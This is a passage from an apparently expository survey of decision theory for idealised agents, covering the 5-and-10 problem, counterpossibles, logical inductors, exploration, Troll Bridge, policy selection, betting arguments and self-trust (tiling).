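Replacing every copy of the agent's source code in the universe would be an obvious improvement, but a commenter on the proof-length conjecture pointed out that it would miss a different program whose output depends on the same mathematical facts. To account for that program, the agent has to reason from "A() returns 1" to the facts that would make A() return 1, and from those facts to what the other program does. This is the same kind of backward reasoning that went wrong in Eisenstat's counterexample. Forbidding it altogether cuts the agent's connection to programs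 that merely resemble it, but allowing it without limit leads the agent to conclude that it controls the consistency of PA.

### Actions as resources

Ordinary logic lets a proof use the same premise any number of times. Linear logic treats premises as resources that a proof uses up. A vending machine might have the rules "$1 → candy bar" and "$1 → gumball". A customer with one dollar can apply either rule but not both, because applying one uses up the dollar.

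A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, models the 5-and-10 problem in this way:

```
TakeFive:  Start → End ⊗ $5
TakeTen:   Start → End ⊗ $10
```

The symbol ⊗ means having both things at once. The agent looks for a proof of Start → End ⊗ $X with X as high as possible. It finds one that uses TakeTen, and this proof is also a plan, since carrying it out means taking the $10.

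So far the agent has no source code, and the problem is trivial. Source code is added by having each rule also produce a record of the choice, from which the agent may infer what its program M returns. If it has taken the $10, for instance, it may infer that M returns "ten". The record is an ordinary fact, which a proof can use repeatedly. It exists only once the agent has acted, so the agent can't use it to rule out an option beforehand. This safeguard fails if M has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M for that long and learn its choice before acting.

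The proposal takes the unusual view that counterfactuals belong to the agent's reasoning before it acts, not to the world it reasons about. The rules for building proofs allow one proof in which the agent takes the $5 and another in which it takes the $10. But Start can be used only once, so within the logic there is no fact about what *would have* happened if the agent had taken the other amount.

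If the agent somehow learned in advance that M returns "five", it could still derive a contradiction from taking the $10, and so prove that taking it yields any payoff at all. According to the proposal, an agent looking for the highest guaranteed payoff would then take the $10, so it can't have learned this from a reliable source. This is, by the proposal's own account, essentially the solution in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order*.

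One critic therefore asked what linear logic had added. The critic had heard a bolder suggestion that a rule against using the chosen action twice might block self-referential proofs. But such a rule would cause trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has to apply "my program takes only box 2" to both the predictor's calculation and its own choice. The proposal avoids this only by treating the program's output as an ordinary fact. Another critic, in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, thought the bug in the 5-and-10 problem was so specific that inventing a formalism without it wasn't particularly hard.

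The proposal's author replied that the method needs no infinite proof search, handles multi-step decisions more neatly, and works for an agent that doesn't know its own source code, although such an agent can't take account of programs that share its code. The author also thought it justifies the agent's behaviour better than modal UDT, which gives no reason for an agent to search for material conditionals.

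These are real advantages, but the rule TakeTen just states that taking the $10 yields $10, so whoever writes the rules must already know what each action leads to. This is obvious in the 5-and-10 problem but disputed in Eisenstat's counterexample.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

Philosophers have debated counterpossibles for decades without reference to proof-searching agents. In the standard theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if α were true, β would be true" holds if β is true in all the possible worlds most like ours in which α is true. If α is impossible, there are no such worlds, so β fails in none of them and the counterpossible is true whatever β is.

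Treating every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as true seems wrong in many cases. Daniel Nolan's well-known example is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, but most people would call this conditional false.

Williamson defends the standard theory in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if α could not be true without β, then β would be true if α were. An impossible α can't be true at all, so it can't be true without β, for any β. Anyone who thinks that some counterpossibles are false has to give up this principle.

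Another argument is that mathematicians use counterpossibles in proofs. To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that p were the largest, and let p! be the product of all whole numbers from 1 to p. Then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both counterpossibles in order to reject the supposition. A theory that makes counterpossibles false whenever their second part is absurd would also rule out this proof.

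Williamson explains the Hobbes example as the result of a useful but fallible habit. We imagine that the first part of a conditional is true, ask whether the second part would then be true, and accept or reject the conditional accordingly. We imagine Hobbes at work in his room and see no reason for distant children to care. The same habit would make us reject "p! + 1 would be both prime and composite", which we accept in the proof, so the habit can't always be right.

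A true counterpossible can still be informative. Someone who learns that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Plato were Socrates can conclude that Plato is not Socrates. But an agent needs to compare its options, and the standard theory is no better for this than the material conditional, because if A() returns 1, "if A() returned 2, U() would return u" is true for every u.

### Counterpossibles in computability theory

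Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that an established branch of mathematics needs false counterpossibles. Computability theorists study which problems an algorithm can solve, and which unsolvable problems would become solvable if others were. No algorithm can determine which sentences of predicate logic are valid (the validity problem), which programs halt, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. But an algorithm that could look up answers to the validity problem would be able to solve the halting problem, and it still couldn't recognise all truths of arithmetic. Textbooks express this with counterfactuals:

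- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too. (True)
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too. (False)

Whether an algorithm exists is a mathematical question, so the first part of both sentences is impossible. If all counterpossibles were true, both sentences would be true, and the distinction these mathematicians study would disappear.

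Jenny considers seven ways to reinterpret such sentences and rejects them all. For example, they can't be material conditionals, because adding to the supposition can make a true one false. "If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still not be" is true, but it becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable.

Another reinterpretation is about imaginary computers that perform infinitely many steps in two minutes, each taking half as long as the one before. Such a machine could solve the validity problem, but it could also solve pairs of problems that computability theorists have proved independent, meaning that a solution to one would not help with the other.

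The strongest alternative is to say that some algorithm solves the halting problem *when given* all the answers to the validity problem. This supposes nothing impossible, and Jenny accepts that it classifies the cases correctly. The objection is that a leading textbook first explains the subject through counterfactuals, without using the idea of an algorithm that is given such answers. This is evidence about how mathematicians come to understand their subject, but weaker evidence that the mathematics itself needs false counterpossibles, since the proofs can do without them.

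Jenny also shows how to give these sentences truth values. The "worlds" come from the Turing degrees, which group problems that are equally hard in this sense. In the actual world, only the problems that algorithms can solve are decidable. In more distant worlds, harder problems are decidable too. As in Lewis's theory, one evaluates a sentence by looking at the nearest worlds where its supposition holds. If the supposition is that the validity problem is decidable, those are worlds where the halting problem is decidable but arithmetical truth isn't. An outright contradiction holds in none of the worlds, so it still implies everything.

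### What an agent could use

Jenny's theory shows that suppositions about mathematics can have definite and different consequences without implying every statement. An agent could use a theory of this form if it had a suitable set of worlds and a measure of how near they are. Jenny's measure comes from existing results in computability theory about which problems reduce to which. Nobody has a comparable theory of how one program's output depends on another's. Jenny's worlds differ only in which problems are decidable, so they don't include one where A() returns a different number.

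Other philosophers allow many more impossible worlds. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno count any set of sentences as a world, even if it leaves out some of its own logical consequences. They treat one impossible world as nearer to ours than another if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, they choose the one that preserves more of the implications a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. Williamson objects that counting sentences is unlikely to give a useful measure when both worlds contain infinitely many. A programmer would also have to decide which background facts are relevant, which is much the same as deciding what the agent's choice affects.

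In worlds of this kind, a sentence can also be true under one name for a thing and not under another. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but a set of sentences can contain "Hesperus is bright" without "Phosphorus is bright". Williamson considers this a defect in a theory of ordinary counterfactuals. It could also cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs a reworded copy of A(), there are impossible worlds where A() returns 1 and the copy returns 2. If one of these worlds counts as nearest, the agent will take both boxes.

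If every world had to contain all its logical consequences, A() and the predictor's copy would still return the same output, but the supposition that A() returns something else would imply everything. The agent needs worlds where a change in A() carries over to the predictor's copy but does not affect the consistency of PA. Logicians are still developing formal systems for counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). To use such a system, a programmer would also need a way to compute, from the source code of A() and U(), which impossible worlds count as nearest.

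## Replacing proof with probability

Most of the agents described so far act on what they can prove about an action's payoff. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements could instead act on an estimate of the payoff, even when it can't find a proof.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about mathematical facts. One of its laws is that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must already be certain of φ, without calculating any digits. What A() returns is also a mathematical fact, so the same law would make the agent certain of its own action before doing any reasoning.

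### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem by treating probabilities as prices. For every sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for φ that day. A slow theorem prover outputs a few more theorems each day. Traders are programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell, and their running time must grow only polynomially with n.

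A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Prices that no efficient trader can exploit form a *logical inductor*. Suppose a program returns an even number for every input, though confirming this for input n takes a long calculation. If the price of "the output for n is even" stayed at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the sentence, and then buy the next. It could keep earning 40 cents a share this way while never risking more than 60 cents. In a logical inductor the price therefore approaches $1, often long before the theorem prover confirms the sentence. If no efficient trader can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

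Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to compute such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices that leave it almost nothing to gain. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The market also prices sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were reliably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were reliably higher, they would profit by selling. The price therefore settles close to 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that a logical inductor comes to strongly trust its own reasoning, which PA can't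 do.

### The bet that is called off

A logical inductor only assigns prices to sentences, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on those prices. The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff *conditional on taking it*. The probability of φ conditional on an action is the price of "φ, and the agent takes the action" divided by the price of "the agent takes the action". It is also the fair price of a bet on φ that is refunded if the agent does something else.

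*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this rule can fail in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the agent faces the problem every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets heavily that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices back, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate and its bet about the $10 is called off, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

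Like a spurious proof, the trader's false claim about the $10 survives because the agent never takes the $10. But this failure requires only a lack of evidence about an untaken action, not Löb's theorem. Whether a logical inductor fails this way depends on how much money each trader starts with.

The example is weaker than it looks, because "if I take the $10, I get $10" has a short proof. A commenter pointed out that the agent would take the $10 if its probabilities obeyed propositional logic and each sentence's probability went to 1 as soon as it was proved. The example therefore matters mainly as a simple model of problems in which the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience.

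*passing troll bridge* (2018) found that the example also fails for the original construction of a logical inductor. That construction limits how much a trader can bet according to how much it could lose. Shares in a proved sentence can't lose money, so a trader can buy any number of them. A trader with very little money can therefore wait for the proof about the $10 and then buy enough shares to outweigh the rich trader. But this loophole gives every proof a direct influence on the agent's action, which is what arguments from Löb's theorem need. The post also states a strong suspicion that, with a suitable order of proofs, any given logical inductor could end up taking either amount.

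### Taking the other action at random

The standard remedy is for the agent to take each action with a small probability ε, whatever it expects the action to yield. A deterministic agent can get the effect of randomness by exploring on day n exactly if the price of the sentence "the agent explores on day n" is below ε. The sentence is then about its own price. As with the 50-cent sentence, the price settles close to ε, and no efficient trader can predict when the agent will explore much better than this price does.

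Suppose ε is 1%, and the rich trader has $1,000. If the only other possible payoff from taking the $10 is nothing, the trader has to keep the conditional price of "the agent gets $10" below 50 cents to make the $10 look worse than the $5. Traders who expect the $10 to pay out buy at that price. If the rich trader has to sell them 20 shares a day, it loses more than $10 each time the agent takes the $10 at random, because each share then pays $1. It runs out of money after at most 100 such days, which takes about 10,000 days. From then on the agent takes the $10 except when it takes the $5 at random, and averages $9.95 a day.

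A commenter suggested keeping the probability of each action above ε in the market's prices alone, without making the agent act on it. The market would then expect that the agent might take the $10, but this isn't enough because, as someone replied, the misleading trader loses money only when the agent actually takes it.

This remedy is related to the chicken rule, and *Troll Bridge* gets from one to the other in small steps. Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an action if it proves that it won't. The rule is first changed so that the agent takes the action if it assigns probability 0 to doing so, then if it assigns any probability below ε. In the final version, the agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

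Exploration costs only five cents a day in this example, but an agent that explores everything will eventually press any button that would destroy the world. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore favours an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent is guaranteed to learn what its actions do only under further assumptions, such as that it knows no action is catastrophic.

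Even harmless exploration can mislead the agent, because the agent learns what happens when it takes an action at random, and this may differ from what happens when it takes the action by choice. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. This is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. With ε at 1%, an agent that takes the $5 whenever it isn't exploring gets about $104 on a normal day, and one that takes the $10 gets about $11. But on any given day the market's probability is already fixed and doesn't change if the agent explores. In its records, the $10 is therefore always worth $5 more, so the agent learns to take it.

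The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the agent gains from its random defections because the opponent can't predict them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too. FairBot avoids this outcome by responding to a proof about its opponent's choice.

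### Troll Bridge for an agent that weighs risks

In the troll bridge problem, an agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh the risk that its logic is inconsistent. If it puts this risk at one in a thousand, and crossing yields 10 if the logic is consistent and −10 if it isn't, then crossing should be worth 9.98 on average.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and compares the expected payoffs of crossing and staying, with ties going to staying. It also follows a chicken rule and crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Let X again be "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". The agent can reason as follows:

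1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is then certain of X. If it gives crossing any probability above 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. An agent with these expectations would stay, so it must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. Therefore □X → X, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

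The agent is now certain that crossing leads to disaster, so it stays. Its estimate of the risk doesn't affect this choice. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point.

The argument still applies to an uncertain agent, even though such an agent can cross on a good estimate without a proof. It depends only on what the agent would do if it had a proof of X, which would override any estimate. According to Demski, the agent doesn't have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

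Experience of safe crossings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a logical inductor faces the bridge every day, exploring now and then, and the troll strikes when the agent crosses at random or PA is inconsistent. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points a day, until it finds the Löbian proof and never chooses to cross again. Demski reports this result without proving it.

An agent that learns by trial and error, without any logic, can also get stuck if the troll punishes exploration. This happens when it starts out pessimistic, because it then crosses only when exploring at random, and the bridge blows up every time. If it starts out optimistic, it crosses by choice and always succeeds, whereas an agent that respects proofs gets stuck however optimistic its starting beliefs are.

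### Loosening the tie between proof and belief

Line 2 of the argument assumes that a proof of X would make the agent believe X. *passing troll bridge* describes a market in which this assumption can fail. The market limits the size of every trade according to the trader's wealth, even when the trade can't lose money, so a trader with little money can no longer make the market accept a newly proved sentence.

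In that post's version, a safe crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0 and staying 0.5. A rich trader, called the enforcer, buys shares in "the agent gets 1 if it crosses" whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and the price can't fall below 50.5 cents until the enforcer has spent all its money. Until then, the expected payoff of crossing is at least 0.505, so the agent crosses.

The enforcer's opponents sell it shares for at most 51 cents, and each share pays $1 unless the agent was exploring. If one crossing in a hundred is an exploration, the sellers lose about 48 cents a share on average. The post's author was extremely confident that traders making such losing bets would almost certainly never catch up with a much richer enforcer, but did not prove it. The argument also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings.

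This market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit the delay between a proof and the change in price. According to the post, it still has all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. But the author called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the right one to work without exploration.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that the solution is unprincipled. Making the agent's beliefs follow proofs more closely improves them by every ordinary standard, since the delay lets other traders make money at the agent's expense. But it would also make the agent stop crossing the bridge. Someone who recommends the looser market needs a reason to stop improving the agent's beliefs at that point, other than getting the right answer to the bridge problem. Demski would be interested in such a reason but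 didn't have one.

### Choosing a policy early

Another approach is to make the important choice before the agent has learned too much. Garrabrant's second obstacle shows why this might help. An agent knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent takes $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, for the same reason that poker players play some weak hands as if they were strong. But the agent learns to take the $10 every time, because the prediction doesn't affect its reward when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can't change what it would have done otherwise.

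UDT would choose a policy using its probabilities from before it learned the bit. A logical inductor has no suitable starting probabilities to go back to, because its first prices can be almost anything. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a fairly early state of the market instead. The market on day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, chooses a program, which then uses the market on day n to pick the action. Most of the knowledge behind the action can therefore come from the late market, used in the way the early market chose.

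This works well in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which a more powerful agent ended up with an empty box. Suppose the predictor has more computing time than the early market but less than the late one. The early market's prices don't yet show what the predictor will do, but they do reflect that the predictor will respond to the chosen program. The program chosen using those prices therefore takes only box 2, and the predictor fills the box. If the predictor required only a 95% probability of taking one box, the best program would take one box slightly more than 95% of the time.

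An agent using this method also pays in Dai's coin-toss example if the "coin" is a mathematical fact too hard for the early market to work out. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, the agent learns to take the $10 because it explores different policies. The post still calls the method a dirty trick, because the results depend on the choice of f. Prices are chaotic if the market is too early, and if it is too late they already reflect the facts that the agent should ignore. The post gives no principled way to find the right moment.

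In Troll Bridge there may be no right moment to choose. An early market won't yet reflect the Löbian proof, but f(n) has to keep growing for the agent to keep learning, so the market on day f(n) eventually will. Choosing early would then only postpone the day when the agent stops crossing. The post only sketches this argument, which its author had not checked in detail, and *passing troll bridge* reports that later discussion raised the possibility of a way across.

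### The betting argument

All these agents judge an action by its conditional expectation, the payoff they expect given that they take it. Causal decision theory instead uses a separate counterfactual expectation, so a person can believe that taking one box is evidence of a higher payoff without believing that it causes one. Demski argues that an agent whose two expectations differ can be made to lose money.

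In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that thinks there is a 1% chance it will take only box 2 also gives box 2 a 1% chance of being full. If it believes that its choice doesn't affect the contents, its counterfactual expectation for taking only box 2 is $10,000. Its expectation conditional on taking only box 2 is $1,000,000, because the predictor is never wrong.

Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract for $2. If the agent takes only box 2, the contract pays the amount in the box minus $10,000. If it takes both boxes, the contract is void. The agent values the contract at 1% of $990,000, or $9,900, and buys it. As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations: if it took only box 2, it would expect to find $10,000, so the contract would be worth nothing, and if it took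 both boxes, the contract would be void. Selling is better either way, so the agent sells and is certain to lose $1.

The argument rests on four premises:

- **The agent gives the action some probability above 0 just before it chooses.** If it were certain to take both boxes, it would pay nothing for the contract.
- **It uses conditional expectations to value a bet made in advance, and counterfactual expectations to choose.** The first half is how people normally bet on uncertain events, and the second half is what it means to follow causal decision theory.
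- **The contract doesn't change anything else.** The agent must not think that buying it will affect its later choice. Small stakes make this more plausible but don't guarantee it.
- **The bookmaker has no inside information.** It needs only the agent's own probability and its two expectations, and it doesn't have to know what the agent will choose.

By the time the agent sells the contract, it has learned what it is about to do. This doesn't justify the trades, because the agent sells regardless of which action it is about to take. It could have foreseen this, so it shouldn't have bought the contract.

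The first premise is easier to dispute. An agent that knows its own code might work out what it will do. The argument then doesn't apply to the actions the agent has ruled out, and those actions cause the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem. If the probability comes only from exploration, the agent might never get to decide about the contract when it matters. Demski answers that a decision theory's advice should be good for any agent, including one that is unsure what it will do or sometimes acts at random.

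Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a choice where causal decision theory recommends an option that loses money on average, then extend it to a series of choices that guarantees a loss.

### Equal in fact, but not by definition

The betting argument favours conditional expectations, but an agent that uses them doesn't cross the troll's bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to satisfy the betting argument and still have the agent cross. The argument requires the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to be equal, but the agent doesn't have to calculate one from the other.

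Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally, so no bookmaker can exploit it. In the Löbian argument, we suppose there is a proof of X, the claim that crossing leads to −10. That proof would lower the conditional expectation, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll wouldn't strike. So □X → X no longer follows, and Löb's theorem gives no proof of X. Without that proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, so the two expectations would differ only if there were a proof of X, which never happens.

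A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations would differ in this way. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and those who do follow it don't cross. Nobody could cross safely, so staying would no longer look like a mistake.

It remains to explain why the two expectations would agree in the first place. Simply giving the agent the right number for crossing doesn't tell us how it should evaluate anything else. Demski would like it to learn the right counterfactuals, and uses Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of only $1 and $10 to show why this is difficult. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both:

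| | Takes only box 2 | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected payoff if the choice doesn't affect the contents** | $5 | $6 |
| **Expected payoff if the prediction follows the choice** | $10 | $1 |

Traders who believe the second row may not make money and take over the market, even though that row turns out to be right whichever action the agent takes. If the agent takes only box 2 and finds $10, traders who believe the first row say that it would have got $11 by taking both. The agent didn't take both, so nothing proves them wrong, and the traders who bet on $1 for that action probably never get their money back.

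Bets that are called off when the action isn't taken would solve this, because traders who believe the second row would recover their stakes on the untaken action and keep their winnings on the other. But the prices of the usual conditional bets respond to proofs, which brings back the problem with the bridge. Demski therefore wants a new kind of conditional bet, whose price doesn't have to follow a proof that the action implies the outcome. This means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, even where it is defined. Demski had not constructed such a bet, and described the approach as a direction for research.

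### Trusting one's own later choices

Later work examines whether an agent that uses conditional expectations would want to keep its decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a property as one that "tiles" if an agent that has it never prefers to change it. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that need a proof before they trust their later decisions. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic beliefs, and Demski and colleagues used this to sketch positive results for UDT.

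The easiest result is for a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. The theorem assumes a fair environment, where the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no realistic agent can settle all its future choices in one calculation.

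In Dai's original version, the agent chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red both times and gets $5. It might then want to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses whole policies.

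To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's separate choices fit together, that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent knows which decision rule it follows. They also assume that, before the agent knows what its future choices are, it expects them to be as good as the best available. They consider this last assumption too strong and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be without knowing the move.

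The theorems also assume that the agent's probabilities are given, and logical induction can't yet supply suitable ones. Its initial probabilities are a poor guide, so Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to.

A variant of the coin-toss example illustrates this. The agent receives $100 on tails if it would pay $10 on heads. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent treat the results of its own calculations in the same way.

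Another problem is that the market has no probability for an observation UDT needs to consider. When an agent learns by thinking, it observes its whole new set of prices. On any given day the market prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence priced that day. In unpublished work, Eisenstat extended the prices to these longer sentences in a way that turns each day's changes into ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more constraints would allow UDT to work with such a market. For example, the expected value of a sum would have to equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general law would also have to believe its instances in very long sentences. They have not yet proved a tiling theorem for this setting.
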